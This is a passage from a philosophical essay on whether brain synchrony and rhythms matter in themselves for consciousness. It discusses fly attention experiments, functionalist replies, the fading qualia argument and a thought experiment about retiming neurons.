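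| Change | Beta response (20–30 Hz) | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Associating the object with reward | Changed | Did not change |
| Altering the object's shape | Changed | Did not change |
| Altering how object and background were lit | Did not change | Changed |
| Sleep-like state | Much weaker | Not reduced |

The beta response therefore seemed to reflect the fly's attention to an object and not only the light that reached its eyes.

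In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, working in van Swinderen's laboratory, showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. When a fly attended to one object, that object's flicker showed up more strongly in its brain activity, so the researchers could tell which object had its attention. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and in the control condition their brain activity matched the larger object's flicker more closely. The researchers then paired the smaller object with a reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains. Afterwards, when both objects were present, the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller one.

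The brain's own beta rhythm also locked to the flicker of the object that had become more interesting. The two could lock even though the flicker was slower than the rhythm. For example, if an object flashes 5 times a second and the rhythm has 25 cycles a second, a flash can arrive at the same point in every fifth cycle.

These experiments are good evidence that beta rhythms accompany attention in an animal very unlike us. They don't show that the rhythm causes attention, because the researchers manipulated the reward and the rhythm followed. The rhythm could be a by-product of whatever directs attention. To find out, someone would have to alter the rhythm directly and see whether the fly attended to something else.

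The step from attention to experience is larger. Flies can't report what they experience, and attention can affect how people respond to things they don't consciously see. Even if flies are conscious and beta rhythms are essential to their attention, the rhythms might matter only because other neurons respond to them.

### What the receiving neurons respond to

Functionalists can agree that a conscious brain needs synchrony. Suppose neuron R receives spikes from 100 neurons, each of which fires 40 times a second, or once every 25 ms. R fires only if at least 50 spikes arrive within 5 ms. If the 100 neurons fire together, all their spikes arrive within 5 ms and R fires. If their spikes are spread evenly over the 25 ms, only about 20 arrive in any 5 ms and R doesn't fire. R receives 4,000 spikes a second in both cases. Synchrony therefore affects R's next state, just as the gap between two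 spikes affected neuron C's.

On this view, a replacement has to reproduce R's responses, and it can do so without physical synchrony. Suppose the 100 neurons don't affect one another within a cycle. A computer can then simulate 25 ms of the first neuron's activity, store the time of its spike, and do the same for each of the others. If each neuron takes a second to simulate, the calculations for spikes in the same simulated millisecond are spread over 100 seconds. When the computer gets to R, the 100 stored spike times are within 5 ms of one another, so the simulated R fires.

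The simulation changes the order of some physical events. It calculates what the first neuron does at 20 ms before it calculates the second neuron's spike at 10 ms. Neither event affects the other, so Lamport's "happened before" relation is unchanged. That is enough to keep the original organization on the looser form of the order-only reading, but not on the stricter form, which requires every pair of events to stay in the same order. So anyone who thinks physical synchrony matters in itself has to reject the looser form, but they don't have to care about durations in seconds.

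We can see this by comparing the simulation with other systems in which R fires once per cycle.

| System | Cycles per second by an ordinary clock | Do the spikes come together physically? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at normal speed | 40 | Yes |
| Brain and surroundings at half speed | 20 | Yes |
| Analogue chip running 1,000 times faster | 40,000 | Yes |
| Simulation of one neuron at a time | About 0.01 | No |

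A theory that required gamma frequencies, as measured by an ordinary clock, would exclude every system here except the normal brain. The evidence gives little support to this requirement, since the rhythm that accompanies attention in flies is slower than gamma. A theory that required only physical synchrony would accept the first three systems and exclude the last. Godfrey-Smith's proposal is closer to the second theory, since he asks for patterns "akin to" those in brains and sets no frequency.

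### Fields and chemicals outside the synapses

The functionalist reply assumes that we have counted everything that responds to synchrony. Neurons also affect one another through the electric fields around them. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues reported that, in slices of rat cortex, weak fields that changed a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt could still strongly influence when it fired, especially if the fields fluctuated fewer than eight times a second. A replacement that copied only the synapses would leave out this influence, and some neurons would fire at different times.

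Chemicals raise a similar difficulty. Seth takes the example of nitric oxide from a 2022 paper by the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons, but it passes freely through cell membranes and doesn't need a synapse. A silicon replacement would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at what Seth calls an infeasible number of places. Cao argues more broadly that evolution has made mental functions depend on many details of the brain's physiology. A material that lacked those details might be unable to perform the functions.

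Functionalists can treat fields and chemicals as further components. We could divide the brain into small cubes and give each a state representing the strength of the field or the concentration of nitric oxide there. Each cube's state would depend on nearby neurons and cubes, and each neuron's state would depend on the cubes around it. A brain's volume is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, so cubes 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide would add about 10<sup>10</sup> components, a tenth of the number of neurons. Cubes one micrometre wide would add about 10<sup>15</sup>, or 12,000 for every neuron. Whether this is feasible depends heavily on how small the cubes have to be, which nobody yet knows.

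Chalmers's definition allows these additions, since it already counts glial cells as components if they play a real part in the processing. Even a chip's wiring diagram can leave out things that matter. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the designs depended on how far certain parts were from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures.

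Johnjoe McFadden holds that consciousness is information that the brain's electromagnetic field physically unites. On this view, numbers in a computer would have the field's effects without being conscious, so adding components doesn't answer someone who identifies experience with the field itself.

We can extend the fading qualia argument to this case. Suppose we shield Dave's neurons from the surrounding field one at a time, and a device injects into each one the current the field would have caused. All his neurons stay alive and fire as before. If his experience depended on their exposure to the field, it would fade while he continued to judge the uniforms bright red. This is as hard to believe as the original case, though Block's objection applies here too. McFadden could also reply that the shielded neurons might still produce a field of their own. To rule out that possibility, we would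 have to cancel that field as well.

### Adding dynamics to functionalism

Several recent proposals try to include more of the brain's dynamics while keeping the idea that organization matters. In *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2026), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a view they call biological computationalism. They argue that brains compute by combining discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes. They also think the brain's large-scale activity is inseparable from the small-scale processes beneath it.

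If they are right, a model that includes only neurons and spikes omits states that affect later ones. This is a reason to include more components and finer detail. It doesn't yet show that physical time matters in itself, because a slowed brain would keep both its continuous processes and the links between scales.

Seth describes a way to test whether scales are separable. A large-scale description is "causally closed" if interventions at a smaller scale add nothing to what it already determines about later large-scale states. We could similarly ask whether knowing a rhythm helps predict which neurons will fire next, once we know everything about the synapses and recent spikes. If it does, the rhythm carries information that the synapses and recent spikes don't. Intervening on the rhythm could then show whether it is a cause.

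Ma and Kanai add two conditions to organizational invariance. A property relevant to consciousness must not depend on how an observer labels the system's states. It must also belong to an organized set of variables that constrain one another, so that changing one affects the later values of the others. A bimetallic strip that bends as it warms meets the first condition but not the second, because a simple description of it has only one variable. A replay, such as the photocopied notebook, also fails the second condition.

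Despite the emphasis on dynamics, neither condition includes a duration. Intervening on a neuron in a slowed brain has the usual effects, only later. The simulation that calculates one neuron at a time also passes, as long as changing one stored spike time can change whether R fires. Ma and Kanai list "temporal continuity at relevant scales" among the further conditions that a theory of consciousness might impose, but they leave it to others to defend.

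Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, assume that experience depends on a system's organization and ask how finely we must describe that organization. They distinguish five levels: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the whole organism, and the organism together with its environment. They treat theories that require a particular material as adding constraints to these levels. On their scheme, physical synchrony could matter if the critical level were intrinsic causal structure, or if synchrony were one of the added constraints. The scheme helps to locate the disagreement about rhythms but can't resolve it, because Chandaria and colleagues don't say which level is right.

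Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, proposes a much broader functionalism than Hilary Putnam's original definition, which described organisms as automata whose transitions involve chance. Kleiner allows any mathematical description, so feeling pain could consist in satisfying certain differential equations. Those equations could specify time constants in milliseconds or require spikes to coincide physically. A view like Prinz's could then be a form of functionalism. Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description fits all the organisms that feel pain.

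This makes functionalism compatible with any of the three readings, but it raises the same problem as Miłkowski's complete causal descriptions. We would need a reason to include a neuron's timing and leave out, say, its mass.

Kleiner also points out that some analogue hardware, including the first BrainScaleS system, already uses continuous time and fine-grained timing. Physical timing is therefore a poor way to separate living things from machines. *Computation & Consciousness* makes a related objection to Seth and Godfrey-Smith, arguing that their case against consciousness being computation depends on an ambiguity in the word "computation". If the word covers continuous processes in physical time, much of what they say brains do may count as computing.

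### A brain without its rhythm

Ordinary experiments on rhythms can't show whether synchrony matters apart from its effects. If researchers disrupt a rhythm and an animal stops attending to an object, the disruption has also changed which neurons fire next. A better test would remove the synchrony but preserve all its effects.

In principle, we could do this with living neurons. Suppose the axons from the 100 neurons each take 30 ms to carry a spike to R. We leave the first neuron alone, make the second fire 0.25 ms late, the third 0.5 ms late, and so on, up to 24.75 ms for the last. To make a neuron fire late, we lengthen the delay on every connection into it and shorten the delay on every connection out of it by the same amount. The last neuron's spikes then take 5.25 ms to reach R, which exactly offsets their late start. All the spikes arrive when they did before, and R fires as usual.

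Each of the 100 neurons still goes through its normal states in response to its normal inputs, but their spikes are now spread evenly over the 25 ms cycle. A nearby electrode would detect little or no 40 Hz rhythm. The spikes would still reach R at the same time. To remove that synchrony too, the experimenters would have to make R respond to a stored record of when each spike was due. They would also have to reproduce the effects of the original electric field, perhaps by injecting current into each neuron as a dynamic clamp does.

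Nobody can do this to a whole brain, but we can work out what the results would mean. If the person began to report dim or disjointed experiences, some part of the brain must have responded to the missing rhythm in a way the experimenters had failed to reproduce. Functionalists would then count that response as part of the brain's functional organization. If the reports stayed the same, the experiment would not settle the dispute, because a change in experience that altered no later state could not show up in a report.

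Retiming the neurons one by one would give a version of the fading qualia argument without silicon. Block's suggestion that experience depends on converting electrical signals into chemical ones would give no reason to expect fading here, because every neuron would still do this. Someone who thinks rhythms matter in themselves would have to say that the person's experience faded because cells that were not affecting one another no longer fired at the same time.

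The best argument that a brain rhythm matters in itself would be that it explains something about experience that its effects don't. Godfrey-Smith attempts such an explanation in his account of how a moment of experience combines sight, touch and mood. But in the retimed brain, sight, touch and mood would still jointly affect what R and other neurons did next, even without a rhythm for them to disturb. He would have to explain what the person's experience had lost.
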